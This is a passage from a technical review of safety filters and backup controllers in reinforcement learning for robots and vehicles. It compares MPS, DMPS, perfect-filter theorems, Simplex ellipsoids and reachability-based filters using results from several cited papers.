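The proof also compares the planner's choice with the best possible sequence of actions, which is valid only if the planner was allowed to choose that sequence. The theorem does not state this condition, and the planner may visit only states from which the plain backup can recover. For the car whose backup brakes at half strength, the best safe driver goes faster than the certified set allows, and DMPS cannot do the same however long its planning horizon. DMPS can therefore improve recoveries inside the certified set, but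 it does not reduce J1 − J2, the performance lost because that set is small.

### The thirteen tasks

Banerjee and colleagues compared DMPS with MPS and other methods on 13 simulated tasks, training each method with five random seeds. Five tasks had fixed surroundings. The other eight combined four scenes with moving obstacles and two kinds of robot, one that could accelerate in any direction (double-integrator dynamics) and one with two separately driven wheels. In dynamic-obs, obstacles circle on the robot's path. In single-gate, the goal lies inside a rotating circular wall with one small opening. Double-gates adds a second rotating wall, and double-gates+ makes both walls thicker, so the robot has less time to get through.

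The table gives the results on the eight moving tasks after training. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps.

| Task | Robot | Takeovers per episode, MPS | Takeovers per episode, DMPS | Return, MPS | Return, DMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dynamic-obs | any direction | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| single-gate | any direction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| double-gates | any direction | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
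| double-gates+ | any direction | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| dynamic-obs | two-wheeled | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| single-gate | two-wheeled | 7.4 | 3.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| double-gates | two-wheeled | 52.5 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| double-gates+ | two-wheeled | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

DMPS averaged 21.3 takeovers per episode and MPS averaged 90.4. These averages match the paper's headline figure of 76 percent fewer takeovers, but its running text gives different averages, 24.7 for DMPS and 124.1 for MPS.

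The best evidence for this view comes from double-gates+ with the robot that can move in any direction. Under MPS, the backup was in control for at least 48 percent of the steps, and the return was −0.9. DMPS used the same check and the same plain backup, and therefore had the same certified set, but its return was 13.0. The safety guarantee can't explain this difference because both methods share it. At the first gate, the MPS backup pushed the robot back out, and even late in training most MPS runs never got past that gate. The DMPS planner took the robot through. Early in training, the robot sometimes got stuck at the second gate because the planner's learned estimate was still too poor to identify which actions led to the centre.

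The penalty for blocked actions may have contributed to the improvement, and the experiments do not separate its effect from the planner's. But the penalty seems not to have been enough by itself, because the version of DMPS with a one-step planner trained in the same way and still did badly.

In several MPS runs, takeovers became more frequent as training went on. Banerjee and colleagues explain that an untrained policy takes many random actions, while a trained one heads more directly for the goal. If an obstacle blocks the direct path, the better-trained policy triggers the filter more often, and a backup that only retreats never takes it along another route. Under DMPS, takeovers declined steadily on the two-gate tasks.

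### Fewer takeovers, little extra return

On other tasks, DMPS removed most of the takeovers but did not raise the return much. For the robot that can move in any direction, takeovers on double-gates fell by 84 percent and the return rose by 10 percent. For the two-wheeled robot on single-gate, DMPS had less than half as many takeovers as MPS, and its return was 0.1 higher. Most of the MPS takeovers on these tasks must have done little harm, causing only a short wait before the opening came round again.

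Two tasks, dynamic-obs and double-gates+ with the robot that can move in any direction, account for three-quarters of the total improvement on the moving tasks. MPS had a negative return on both. The loss from a backup that ignores the task was largest where the backup kept the robot from ever finishing. The same number of takeovers could also have very different effects. MPS took over about 144 times per episode on both versions of dynamic-obs, but its return was −1.3 with the robot that can move in any direction and 6.3 with the other robot.

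Banerjee and colleagues report that DMPS achieved 29 percent higher returns than MPS. In their table, the returns across all 13 tasks total 276.3 for DMPS and 196.6 for MPS. The MPS total is 29 percent lower, which makes the DMPS total about 40 percent higher. Neither percentage is much evidence about backups, because the tasks use different reward scales and much of the difference comes from two tasks on which neither method needed a takeover after training.

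Those tasks are obstacle and obstacle2, which have a single fixed obstacle and account for 46 of the 80 points between the totals. On obstacle, MPS averaged 8.6 with a standard deviation of 47.9, which is consistent with four good runs of about 32.6 and one very bad run. On obstacle2, MPS scored −1.8 and DMPS 20.2. The trained MPS policy had no takeovers, so its recovery regret was zero and it must have lost return through its own actions, probably by staying away from the goal. It may have learned to do this from the backup during training. But TD3, the learning algorithm DMPS is built on, scored −1.2 on obstacle2 with no backup and only a penalty for unsafe steps, so the penalty alone could have produced the same behaviour.

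On all eight moving tasks, CPO, PPO-Lag and TD3, which discourage unsafe behaviour without using a backup, had negative returns and did worse than MPS. Their policies learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles. Even a backup that ignores the task can therefore be better than a penalty. The experiments don't measure the highest return a safe policy could achieve, and some loss may remain under DMPS too.

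### Objections to planning the recovery

DMPS needs a perfect model of a deterministic machine, but real machines face wind, friction and sensor errors. Banerjee and colleagues expect they could extend DMPS to random disturbances, as earlier researchers did with MPS. Li and Bastani, for example, simulated many noisy recoveries and drew a box around the sampled states at each step. Their filter accepted an action only if the planned recovery stayed clear of danger by the width of these boxes.

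This would take a lot of computation in DMPS because the planner has to check every state it considers. Each check takes about 46,000 simulated recoveries at a tolerance of 0.01 percent (see the previous section), so a plan that examines 1,000 states would need about 46 million. A designer could loosen the tolerance or calculate the margins directly, but both have the drawbacks described there.

Planning is slow even with a perfect model. It took 0.4 seconds for each step on which the check failed, or about 10 seconds per episode on double-gates+ with the robot that can move in any direction. A car moving at 20 metres per second covers 8 metres in 0.4 seconds, so the plan would start from a position the car had already left. Banerjee and colleagues point out that their program was unoptimised Python on a single processor core, and that a faster language and more cores would cut the time.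 A designer could also let the plain backup act until the plan is ready, but this would lose some of the return that planning was meant to preserve.

A planner is also harder to trust than a fixed backup manoeuvre. Auto GCAS can perform only one manoeuvre, so engineers know in advance what it will do. The DMPS planner samples actions at random and uses a neural network to rank them, so it may recover differently from the same state each time. The safety proof does not depend on the planner's choices, however. The first action of any plan must lead to a state from which the plain backup can recover, and the plain backup is still available if the search fails. A bad ranking can waste time or reward, but it can't make the machine unsafe as long as the check and the model are correct. Engineers must also verify that the search always finishes or aborts in time.

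DMPS and other forms of MPS need a description of the safe states before they can plan a recovery, but for a robot driving fast over rough ground, it may be impossible to specify which states will tip it over. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (Pflueger and Everett, 2025) addresses this problem with a filter that uses a simulator to test whether the robot could return from the next state to its current one, on the assumption that a robot can never recover from a real failure. If the filter finds no way back, it gets another action from the task policy, and it ends the run after a set number of attempts. This avoids a backup that ignores the task, but only where the robot can start again, as it can in training.

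### Teaching the task policy to avoid the backup

*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) instead attributes the poor performance of MPS to a task policy that does not account for safety and so triggers the backup too often. If that is right, designers can leave the backup as it is and train the task policy to stop proposing actions that fail the check.

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train the backup only to minimise the chance of ever breaking a safety rule. A safer backup can rescue the machine from more states, so this training enlarges the certified set, which the DMPS planner cannot do. The task policy is trained separately, with a value of zero assigned to every action the filter blocks. Since the method assumes that rewards are never negative, no action can be worth less. For problems with a small, finite number of states and actions, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that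 the task policy's value estimates converge to those of the best policy that uses only permitted actions. A policy that follows these estimates would choose a permitted action that earns something over a blocked one, so training the backup without regard for the task should eventually reduce task performance very little.

They also tested a neural-network version on the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. It earned more than the methods they compared it with and kept violations low. They conclude that separating reward from safety is effective, which is nearly the opposite of what DMPS does. However, they did not test the same filter with a backup that takes the task into account, so the results do not show which remedy recovers more return. DMPS uses both remedies, since it penalises blocked actions and also plans better ones.

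### The 2026 rerun

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* reran MPS and DMPS but left out the moving tasks where DMPS had gained most from better recoveries. On the five fixed tasks the two studies share, the average returns almost match those in the 2024 paper. The rerun used that paper's settings for both methods, so the agreement confirms that other researchers can reproduce the results but provides little evidence of how the methods would perform under different settings.

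The rerun added two harder obstacle courses. DMPS scored 4.3 on one and 11.3 on the other, while MPS scored −0.7 and −1.1. Both differences favour planning, but with standard errors of 2 to 8 points, five runs are too few to be conclusive. MPS did slightly better than DMPS on mountain_car, as it had in 2024.

DMPS, which plans the recovery, earned no more reward than MPS on Hopper. The planner can choose only states from which the backup can recover. These were probably all close to standing, so the planner could do almost nothing to make the robot hop.

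## The view that a permissive enough filter costs nothing in the long run

Other researchers focus on which actions the filter blocks rather than on the backup controller. They argue that if the filter blocks only dangerous actions, a task policy trained with it for long enough will perform as well as any safe policy can. Oh and colleagues proved this for an ideal filter in October 2025. They call it a misconception that enforcing safety inevitably limits performance.

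### The perfect filter and the filtered process

Researchers usually describe a learning problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward for each action and a discount factor γ. Oh and colleagues add a set *F* of failure states and look for the policy that solves

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ] subject to P[ *s*ₜ ∉ *F* for every *t* ] = 1

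This is their *safety-critical decision process*, in which the machine must never fail.

An action counts as safe if every state it could lead to belongs to the largest safe set. Once a machine leaves that set, no policy can be certain of avoiding failure, so the policies that never fail are exactly those that choose only safe actions. A *perfect filter* is a fixed rule φ that turns the proposed action *a* in state *s* into the executed action φ(*s*, *a*). It meets two conditions everywhere in the largest safe set:

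- φ(*s*, *a*) is safe, whatever *a* is.
- φ(*s*, *a*) = *a* whenever *a* is safe.

Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the environment. In this *filtered decision process*, the task policy may propose any action, and the machine responds to the filtered action φ(*s*, *a*). The car from the earlier examples becomes one whose accelerator stops working when it is going too fast for its distance from the wall. The task policy can learn about this the same way it learns about friction.

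### The three claims and their proof

The theorem makes three claims.

1. **Safety.** The machine never leaves the largest safe set during training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
2. **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes, with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards, also converges on the filtered one.
3. **Optimality.** If a task policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered process, then the same policy running through the same filter comes within ε of the best return of any policy that never fails.

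The first claim holds because every episode starts in the largest safe set and every executed action keeps the machine there. The second holds because the filtered process is an ordinary decision process, so existing convergence proofs apply to it as long as their conditions on exploration and step size are still met.

The third claim follows from comparing the two problems in both directions. A policy that never fails proposes only safe actions, which the filter leaves unchanged. It therefore earns the same return in the filtered process, so the best filtered return is at least as high as the best safe return. Conversely, the machine executes only safe actions in the filtered process, whatever the task policy proposes. Those executed actions amount to a policy that never fails and has the same return, so the best filtered return can't be higher than the best safe return, and the two must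 be equal.

Oh and colleagues write this argument with the Bellman equation, which defines the best achievable return from each state:

V(*s*) = max over *a* of { r(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) + γ E[V(*s*′)] }

As *a* ranges over all actions, φ(*s*, *a*) ranges over exactly the safe ones, so the equation is the same as the one for the best safe policy. Because γ is below 1, it has only one solution.

The proof does not depend on which safe action the filter substitutes for an unsafe one. A perfect filter that brakes hard therefore allows the same best return as one that plans a detour, so in the long run a backup controller designed without regard to the task should not reduce task performance.

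Two other groups had proved related results. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hunt, Fulton and colleagues used a filter that replaces a blocked action with a random permitted one. They proved that a learning algorithm able to find the best policy without the filter will find the best safe policy with it, where "safe" means that the filter's monitor permits every action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues showed that the best return is the same whether a designer treats the filter as part of the environment or the policy. Both results are relative to whatever set of safe actions the designer supplies. In the notation of the four gaps, they make J3 equal to J2. Oh and colleagues also use the largest safe set, which makes J2 equal to J1 as well.

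### Training inside the filter

Before this theorem, researchers had good reason to expect a lasting loss. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) warned that a planner that ignores its filter will "unwittingly" trigger it, so the machine keeps abandoning efficient plans for emergency manoeuvres that reduce performance. Hu and Fisac later co-wrote the theorem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) noted that learning with a correcting filter is generally not guaranteed to achieve the best return if the learning algorithm ignores the corrections.

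Hu and colleagues solved the problem by including the filter in the planner's predictions. When overtaking a distracted driver, their simulated car avoided positions where an unlikely swerve by that driver would force an emergency manoeuvre. Across their driving tests, performance improved by at least 16 percent on average over a planner that left the filter out of its predictions.

Training with the filter running can have the same effect without an explicit model of the filter. The robot that heads straight for a pillar until its backup stops it would learn that going straight gets no reward and that steering round the pillar gets the full reward. If it trains without the filter, it has never been held in front of the pillar, so it may keep proposing the same blocked move after deployment.

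Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the difference on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight, with a maximum return of 250. A policy trained without the filter earned 222.1 on its own and 200.2 with the filter added. A policy trained inside the filter, with a penalty for each correction and only safe starting states, earned 214.1. Its commands also changed less than half as fast, which indicates less chatter. Part of the remaining loss was unavoidable, because the safety limits were 5 percent narrower than the figure of eight. A simpler method, training without the filter but with a small penalty for breaking the limits, did nearly as well, earning 210.3 with the filter added. The spread of each result was about 14 points.

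*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference with a simulated car that has to drive in circles between walls. The policy averaged 19.2 when trained through the filter and 9.0 when trained without it.

Adding a filter late can also harm a machine that competes against others. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) raced simulated four-legged robots against each other to a touchdown line. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The table shows win rates in percent against a common pool of opponents in two games, one in which both robots have the same aim and one with an attacker and a defender.

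| Training method | Same aim, no filter | Same aim, filter added later | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, filter added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 46.0 |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 41.6 |
| CPO | 37.6 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| PPO-Lag | 37.2 | 44.6 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

Robots that trained inside the filter won 76.5 percent of games with the same aim and 77.5 percent of the attack-and-defence games. Adding a filter should have won some games, since a violation loses the game, but the win rates of three of the four methods fell by 10 to 22 points in attack and defence. Two of those three won less often even though their violation rates fell by about 8 points, so the overrides must have lost them more games than the added safety saved. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter repeatedly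 propose unsafe actions in some states. Results varied between training runs, with standard deviations of up to 13 points.

The theorem also requires the same filter at deployment, and a policy trained with a filter can fail badly without it. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter from the drone policy, its score fell from 214.1 to 31.2.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks for safe learning. Both use a small car with two driven wheels. In Goal, the car has to reach a fixed target while avoiding four pillars and the surrounding wall. In Circle, it gets more reward the faster it drives and the closer it stays to a circle inside the wall.

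Since nobody can compute the largest safe set for such a car exactly, the researchers trained a backup by reinforcement learning and built two approximate filters from it. The rollout filter works like MPS with a horizon of 100 steps, and permits an action if the simulated car comes almost to a stop. The value filter uses a neural network's estimate of whether the car is still safe instead of a simulation. They chose its margin by trying several and comparing returns and violations.

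Oh and colleagues trained the task policy with SAC, a standard algorithm. For comparison, they also trained CPO and a version of SAC without a filter, in which each episode ended at the first violation. Each method had five random seeds and a budget of 100,000 steps on Goal or 150,000 on Circle. They plotted the returns as learning curves.

| Method | Return on Goal | Return on Circle | Violations during training |
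|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout filter | Level with plain SAC | Highest | None on either task |
| SAC, value filter | Level with plain SAC | Level with plain SAC | Some, but fewer than without a filter |
| SAC, no filter | Level with the filters | Below the rollout filter | Second most on Goal, most on Circle |
| CPO | Lower within the budget, level after longer training | Very low within the budget, level with plain SAC after longer training | Most on Goal, second most on Circle |

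No violations occurred under the rollout filter, which supports the first claim. The violation counts don't cover the 2 million simulated steps used to train the backup.

The returns are weaker evidence for the third claim. On Circle, plain SAC earned less than a filtered policy even though it could drive the same way, so it is a poor stand-in for the best safe policy. The tasks also offer little reward for danger, so a filter has few chances to reduce the return. The circle lies inside the wall, and Oh and colleagues note that the shortest route to the goal often misses every obstacle. Two perfect filters would have the same best return, but the rollout filter clearly beat the value filter on Circle. At least one must have lost return through filter errors or incomplete learning, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

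### The best safe policy may earn much less

The theorem leaves J0 − J1, the performance lost by requiring safety, unchanged. Zhang and colleagues built a task in which that gap is large and the best safe controller is known. A point moves along a line with limited acceleration and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest 2 units from the centre. They trained policies through an exact filter and through a cruder one that assumes the point can change its velocity instantly.

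| Controller | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller, worked out mathematically | −219.37 | 100% |
| Policy trained through the exact filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| Policy trained through the crude filter, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Policy trained through the crude filter, loose setting | −187.46 | 0% |

This is a more direct test of the theorem than the Safety Gymnasium tasks. The policy trained through the exact filter came within 0.03 points of the best safe return. The cautious version of the crude filter lowered the return by 22 points, though not all of that is due to conservatism, since the filter's estimate of how quickly the point can brake is also wrong. Any filter that keeps the point safe gives up at least 32 points relative to the best unconstrained policy, because some unconstrained policy must earn at least −187.46 (last row).

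### A goal outside the certified set

A policy can lose its entire return if the certified set is small, however long it trains. Suppose a braking test starts the car at rest six metres from the wall and awards 10 points if it crosses a line two metres from the wall at 1.7 metres per second or more. With full brakes, the car can do this safely by accelerating for 1.7 seconds, holding its speed until the line, and then stopping about half a metre short of the wall. J0 and J1 are both 10.

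With the half-strength backup from the earlier examples, the car can cross the line at no more than 1.4 metres per second, so it never earns the points, and J2, J3 and J4 are all zero. More training changes nothing, because the learning algorithm never receives a reward. Its convergence guarantee still holds, but every policy now earns zero and is therefore optimal.

The loss falls abruptly as the filter improves. A backup that brakes at a fraction *b* of full strength permits *v*² ≤ 4*b* at the line, and the test requires *v*² of at least 2.89. The best return is therefore zero at 72 percent of full strength and 10 at 73 percent. A better backup or a more accurate model could raise the best return, but only by enlarging the certified set enough to cross that threshold.

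Conversely, a filter can be far from perfect without reducing task performance. It is permissive enough if it leaves every action of some best safe policy unchanged, whatever else it forbids, because J3 then equals J1 by the same reasoning as in the proof. In Goodall and Belardinelli's plain cart task, for example, all three filters earned the maximum reward.

Oh and colleagues conclude that a "sufficiently permissive" filter preserves the best return, but their theorem covers only a perfect filter and gives no bound for a nearly perfect one. Zhang and colleagues say the theorem guarantees nothing about their own learned filter. Wu and colleagues extended the theorem to games between two robots and list imperfect filters as an open problem. An imperfect filter may still do well in practice. On a simulated humanoid walking near people, Zhang and colleagues' filter raised the share of safe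 episodes from 80.4 to 99.95 percent, and the robot kept 97 percent of its unfiltered return.

If disturbances have no upper bound, the largest safe set may be empty, in which case no perfect filter exists. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that if a designer instead accepts a small probability of failure, there may be no single most permissive filter. Suppose traffic sends a robot left or right with equal probability, and each route has a shortcut with a 1.6 percent risk of failure. Using one shortcut adds 0.8 percent to the overall risk, and using both adds 1.6 percent. Under a limit of 1 percent, a filter can permit either shortcut but not both. Neither choice is more permissive than the other, but one may earn more reward.

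### Policies that learn slowly or not at all

Even with a perfect filter, training may not find the best policy. Markgraf and colleagues call one obstacle action aliasing. Suppose a correcting filter caps the car's acceleration at −0.2 and the best choice would be −0.6. Proposals of 0, 0.5 and 1 all become −0.2 and earn the same reward, so the learning algorithm gets no signal that 0 is closer to the best choice than 1. In their example with a simulated quadrotor, the policy was still proposing an unsafe action after 50 updates, and the filter replaced it with a safe action that was not the best one.

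A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. This often improved returns in their tests, but it changes the objective the policy is trained to maximise, and in a navigation task it slightly reduced one algorithm's return. Oh and colleagues leave open how fast a policy learns inside a filter, so a designer can't use the theorem to work out how much training is enough.

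Many task policies do not learn. A hand-written controller keeps proposing the same actions however often the filter blocks them, and the most permissive filter may not be the best one for it. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) simulated a quadrotor with a fixed controller flying past two obstacles. A standard filter made the smallest possible correction at each step. Their filter enforced the same safety condition but also used a neural network to estimate how much correction would be needed later, and it could change a safe command early to avoid larger changes afterwards. Over 100 new starting points, this roughly halved the average total correction. A perfect filter could not do this, because it never alters a safe action. Autenrieb and colleagues measured corrections, not return, so how much task performance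 their filter would save is unknown.

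## How a cautious estimate of the safe region limits the task policy

The theorem in the previous section applies only to a filter that uses the largest safe set. Real filters use a smaller certified set, and J1 − J2 is the performance lost as a result. The three views differ on how large this loss is and how much of it a designer can recover.

A car that brakes at *a* metres per second squared can stop within *d* metres from any speed up to √(2*ad*). If its brakes deliver 8, a car 16 metres from a wall may safely travel at up to 16 metres per second. If the designer assumes they deliver only 4, the filter limits the car to 11.3, which is 29 percent slower. Underestimating the brakes by 10 percent lowers the limit by about 5 percent. At 16 metres per second, the car has to start braking 32 metres from the wall under the cautious assumption, instead of 16. Beyond 32 metres the error makes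 no difference, because the filter doesn't intervene under either assumption.

Overestimating the brakes is more dangerous than underestimating them. If the filter is set for a deceleration of 8 m/s² and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², a car that starts braking 16 metres from a wall at 16 m/s hits it at 11.3 m/s. Designers who are unsure therefore choose the lower figure.

A weak backup, such as the half-strength brakes in the earlier examples, shrinks the certified set in the same way. Better measurements would not enlarge the set in this case, because the designer already knows what the brakes can do.

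A short simulation horizon can restrict the task policy even more. Suppose the backup controller brakes fully, but the filter simulates it for only one second and requires the car to be at rest by then. Full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second in that time, so the filter rejects any speed above 8 metres per second, even on an empty runway.

### Fitting an ellipsoid inside the safe region

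Some certified sets are small because the designer chose a simple shape. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, describe how engineers first built Simplex systems, including one for automated F-16 landings. They approximate the machine by linear equations and write the safety limits as linear constraints. A convex optimisation program then finds a backup controller *u* = *Kx* and a matrix *P*, where *x* lists the machine's state variables measured from a resting point. The certified set is

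*x*ᵀ*Px* < 1

The estimated safe region is the inside of an ellipsoid. The quantity *x*ᵀ*Px* is a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that keeps falling while the backup is in control, so the state stays in the region. The task policy may do anything while the state is there, and the backup takes over near the boundary. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) notes that designers often switch slightly earlier to allow for movement between checks.

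The shape of a certified set can exclude states that are safe. Suppose a car on a straight track between two walls, each 1 metre from the centre, can accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. At the centre it can travel at up to √2, or about 1.41, metres per second and still stop in time. If the backup pulls the car towards the centre like a spring, with *u* = −*x*, where *x* is the distance from the centre, then *x*² + *v*² stays constant, so the circle *x*² + *v*² ≤ 1 is a valid certified set. It permits only 1 metre per second at the centre and covers 59 percent of the area of the largest safe set. A tilted ellipse can cover more, but no ellipse fills the corners of the largest set. At one corner, the car is beside the left wall and moving right at 2 metres per second, with the whole track in which to stop.

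*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a second problem that arises when one Lyapunov function has to work in every operating condition: the worst condition determines the size of the ellipsoid in all of them. But the check takes very little computation, since the computer only evaluates one quadratic expression.

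### Computing the recovery while the machine runs

An ellipsoid can serve as the region where a recovery ends, while the machine operates over a much larger area. Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, brought this idea to Simplex to use the task policy as much as possible. As Abdi and colleagues explain it, the filter computes every state the machine could reach if the task policy acted for one more control interval and the backup acted from then on. If any of those states is unsafe, the backup takes over. The MPS check has the same structure but simulates only one path. Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo (2021), in *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, say that adding this computation to the Lyapunov method "largely increases" the region open to the task policy.

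The computation is hard to finish in time. In *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances*, Abate and Coogan (2020) tested a filter of this kind on three simulated vehicles, where neighbouring vehicles had to stay within 8 units of each other. Unknown disturbances of up to 0.1 acted on each vehicle's acceleration, and the backup pulled the vehicles together like springs. At each step, the filter calculated a box containing every state the vehicles could reach under the backup. A state passed if the whole box fitted inside a small ellipsoid at some moment in the next second.

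In the simulation, the vehicles left the ellipsoid and remained safe. A filter confined to the ellipsoid would have kept them inside it. However, each decision took 0.54 seconds on average and the simulation needed one every 0.01 seconds, so the program was 54 times too slow to control real vehicles. Abate and Coogan used a general-purpose optimisation tool in MATLAB, and dedicated code would probably be much faster.

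The boxes also make the filter more cautious than necessary. A box around a curved region includes states the vehicles cannot reach, and the filter rejects an action if any of these states lies outside the ellipsoid. Jäger and colleagues explain that this excess builds up when a program encloses the region again at every step, which makes long recoveries hard to certify. Tighter shapes reduce the excess but take longer to compute. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) kept the computation manageable for autonomous cars by predicting only a short time ahead. Its filter switches to the backup if the region the car could reach overlaps an obstacle or the region another car could reach.

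### Backups that do more than stop

The certified set contains only states from which the filter's backup can succeed, however precisely the filter computes the recovery. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) and *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) both make this point about correcting filters that simulate a backup. The second also computes a backup controller and a larger final region in advance.

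Another remedy is to let the backup controller manoeuvre before it stops. *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers* (Singletary, Swann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a heavy truck behind a lighter car. Suppose both travel at 20 metres per second, and the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared but the truck at only 4. If both brake fully, the car stops in 25 metres and the truck in 50, so the truck has to stay at least 25 metres behind. If the truck can instead leave the lane within two seconds without slowing down, a gap of 16 metres is enough, as long as the next lane is empty.

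The backup controller of Singletary and colleagues performs a chosen manoeuvre for a fixed time, then switches smoothly to stopping the drone. At each step, the filter simulates this whole sequence from the current state. If the sequence ends safely, it becomes the new recovery plan. If not, the filter keeps the previous plan, which has slightly less time left. Singletary and colleagues claim in their theorem that the certified set becomes strictly larger, but they prove only that it never becomes smaller. A badly chosen manoeuvre doesn't shrink the certified set, because the filter can always skip it and stop the drone immediately.

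They simulated two manoeuvres. In "evade", the drone climbs before stopping, which helps when a pilot reacts too late to an obstacle. In "carry on", the drone holds the pilot's latest command for a while before stopping. The benefit of this comes from the way the filter blends the two controllers:

*u* = λ*u*_pilot + (1 − λ)*u*_backup, with λ = 1 − exp(−β*h*)

*h* measures how much room the planned recovery leaves, and β sets how sharply the filter reacts. Near the boundary, λ is close to zero and the backup dominates. With an ordinary backup, a skilled pilot flying along the edge of the permitted area would keep losing speed. With "carry on", the backup's first action is the pilot's own command, so the drone follows that command even when λ is small. In the simulations, λ was often lower with the manoeuvres than without, yet the drone followed the desired velocity much more closely. The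 pilot's nominal share of control, λ, was therefore a poor measure of lost performance.

Singletary and colleagues then flew two small quadrotors. The evading drone moved sideways so that its downwash would not disturb the other. In simulation, two drones that met head-on deadlocked under the plain backup, but the manoeuvres let them pass. The filter ran 100 times per second on a microcontroller, so this remedy needs very little computing power. It needs more information, however, because each drone must know the other's state and current manoeuvre. The results appear as plots of position and velocity, so it is hard to say how much flying time or speed the manoeuvres saved.

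A designer can also combine several backups, since the machine is safe in any state from which at least one of them can keep it safe. *SafeSpace* (2026) joins the certified sets of several backups in this way. This is harder with a correcting filter, because the constraints from the different sets have to hold at the same time and a command that satisfies one may violate another. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) enlarges the set as the machine runs, using stretches of backup trajectories to extend the region where a recovery may end.

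### Updating the certified set from data

If the designer's bound on disturbances is too pessimistic, better manoeuvres cannot recover the loss. Gruber and Althoff, in *Scalable Robust Safety Filter with Unknown Disturbance Set*, estimate the bound from measurements. They fit a linear model to recorded data, along with the smallest box of disturbances that explains all the data, and use these to compute a backup controller and a certified set. If a later measurement falls outside the box, the method enlarges the box just enough to include it and recomputes the backup and the set. They also prove that giving the backup more steps to recover never reduces their measure of the set's size.

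With a good model, the certified set can be close to the largest safe set. In a two-variable example without disturbances, it nearly filled a tight approximation of that set. The filter changed only the first two commands in a run of about 200 steps, far fewer than an earlier filter changed on the same problem.

In a three-variable example, the real disturbances were at most 0.04 in each direction. The program first estimated limits between 0.036 and 0.040 from 100 measurements, which was slightly too small. It made 38 updates over the next 100,000 steps, most of them early. Each update widened the estimated range of disturbances, which can only shrink the largest safe set, yet the certified set grew in some directions while it shrank in others. The states it gained must already have been safe before the update, but the program had left them out because it fits a set with a limited number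 of facets. Some of the conservatism therefore came from this approximation rather than the disturbances.

More variables make the calculation much harder. The table gives the average time for one update on a laptop. The filter had to issue a command every 0.1 seconds.

| Machine | Variables | First calculation | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | 3 | not reported | 0.057 s |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 19 s | 0.145 s |
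| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 40 min | 1.01 s |

For the two quadrotors, Gruber and Althoff kept updates quick by only rescaling the shapes from the first calculation. A method that closely approximates the largest set took more than a minute with three variables. With six, they stopped it after 24 hours.

The backup controls the machine during each update. The 20 updates for the larger quadrotor took about 20 seconds in a run of nearly three hours, so they took very little time away from the task. The more serious problem is that the guarantee lapses when a measurement contradicts the model and returns only once the update is complete. A designer who assumes a generous bound from the start avoids these lapses but has a smaller certified set all the time.

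### Choosing among backups by context

Jäger and colleagues study a wheeled delivery robot that has to stay within 1 metre of a path. They use more than one backup controller and adjust the certified set to how sharply the path ahead bends. The backups are path-following controllers with different speeds and look-ahead distances.

1. Before deployment, a program finds a small ellipsoid around the path in which a backup is stable at every curvature the robot might meet.
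2. The program divides the possible positions and headings into cells. For each narrow range of curvatures, it tests whether the backup brings every state in a cell into the ellipsoid without breaking the limit. It splits cells that fail and tests the pieces.
3. While driving, the robot estimates the curvature of the path ahead and keeps only the cells that passed for every curvature it may meet during a recovery.
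4. The task policy stays in control as long as the predicted next state lies in such a cell for at least one backup.

The certified set can grow with each extra backup controller and shrink with each extra condition the robot might meet. If the path ahead is known to be nearly straight, for example, the filter can allow states that would be dangerous only on a sharp bend.

In simulation, Jäger and colleagues reversed the task policy's steering for three seconds and recorded how far the robot had strayed when the backup took over. They ran 1,000 trials for each arrangement.

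| Backup | Average distance from path at takeover | Largest distance at takeover | Largest distance at any time | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 1.0 m/s | 0.406 m | 0.601 m | 0.982 m | 2.8 s |
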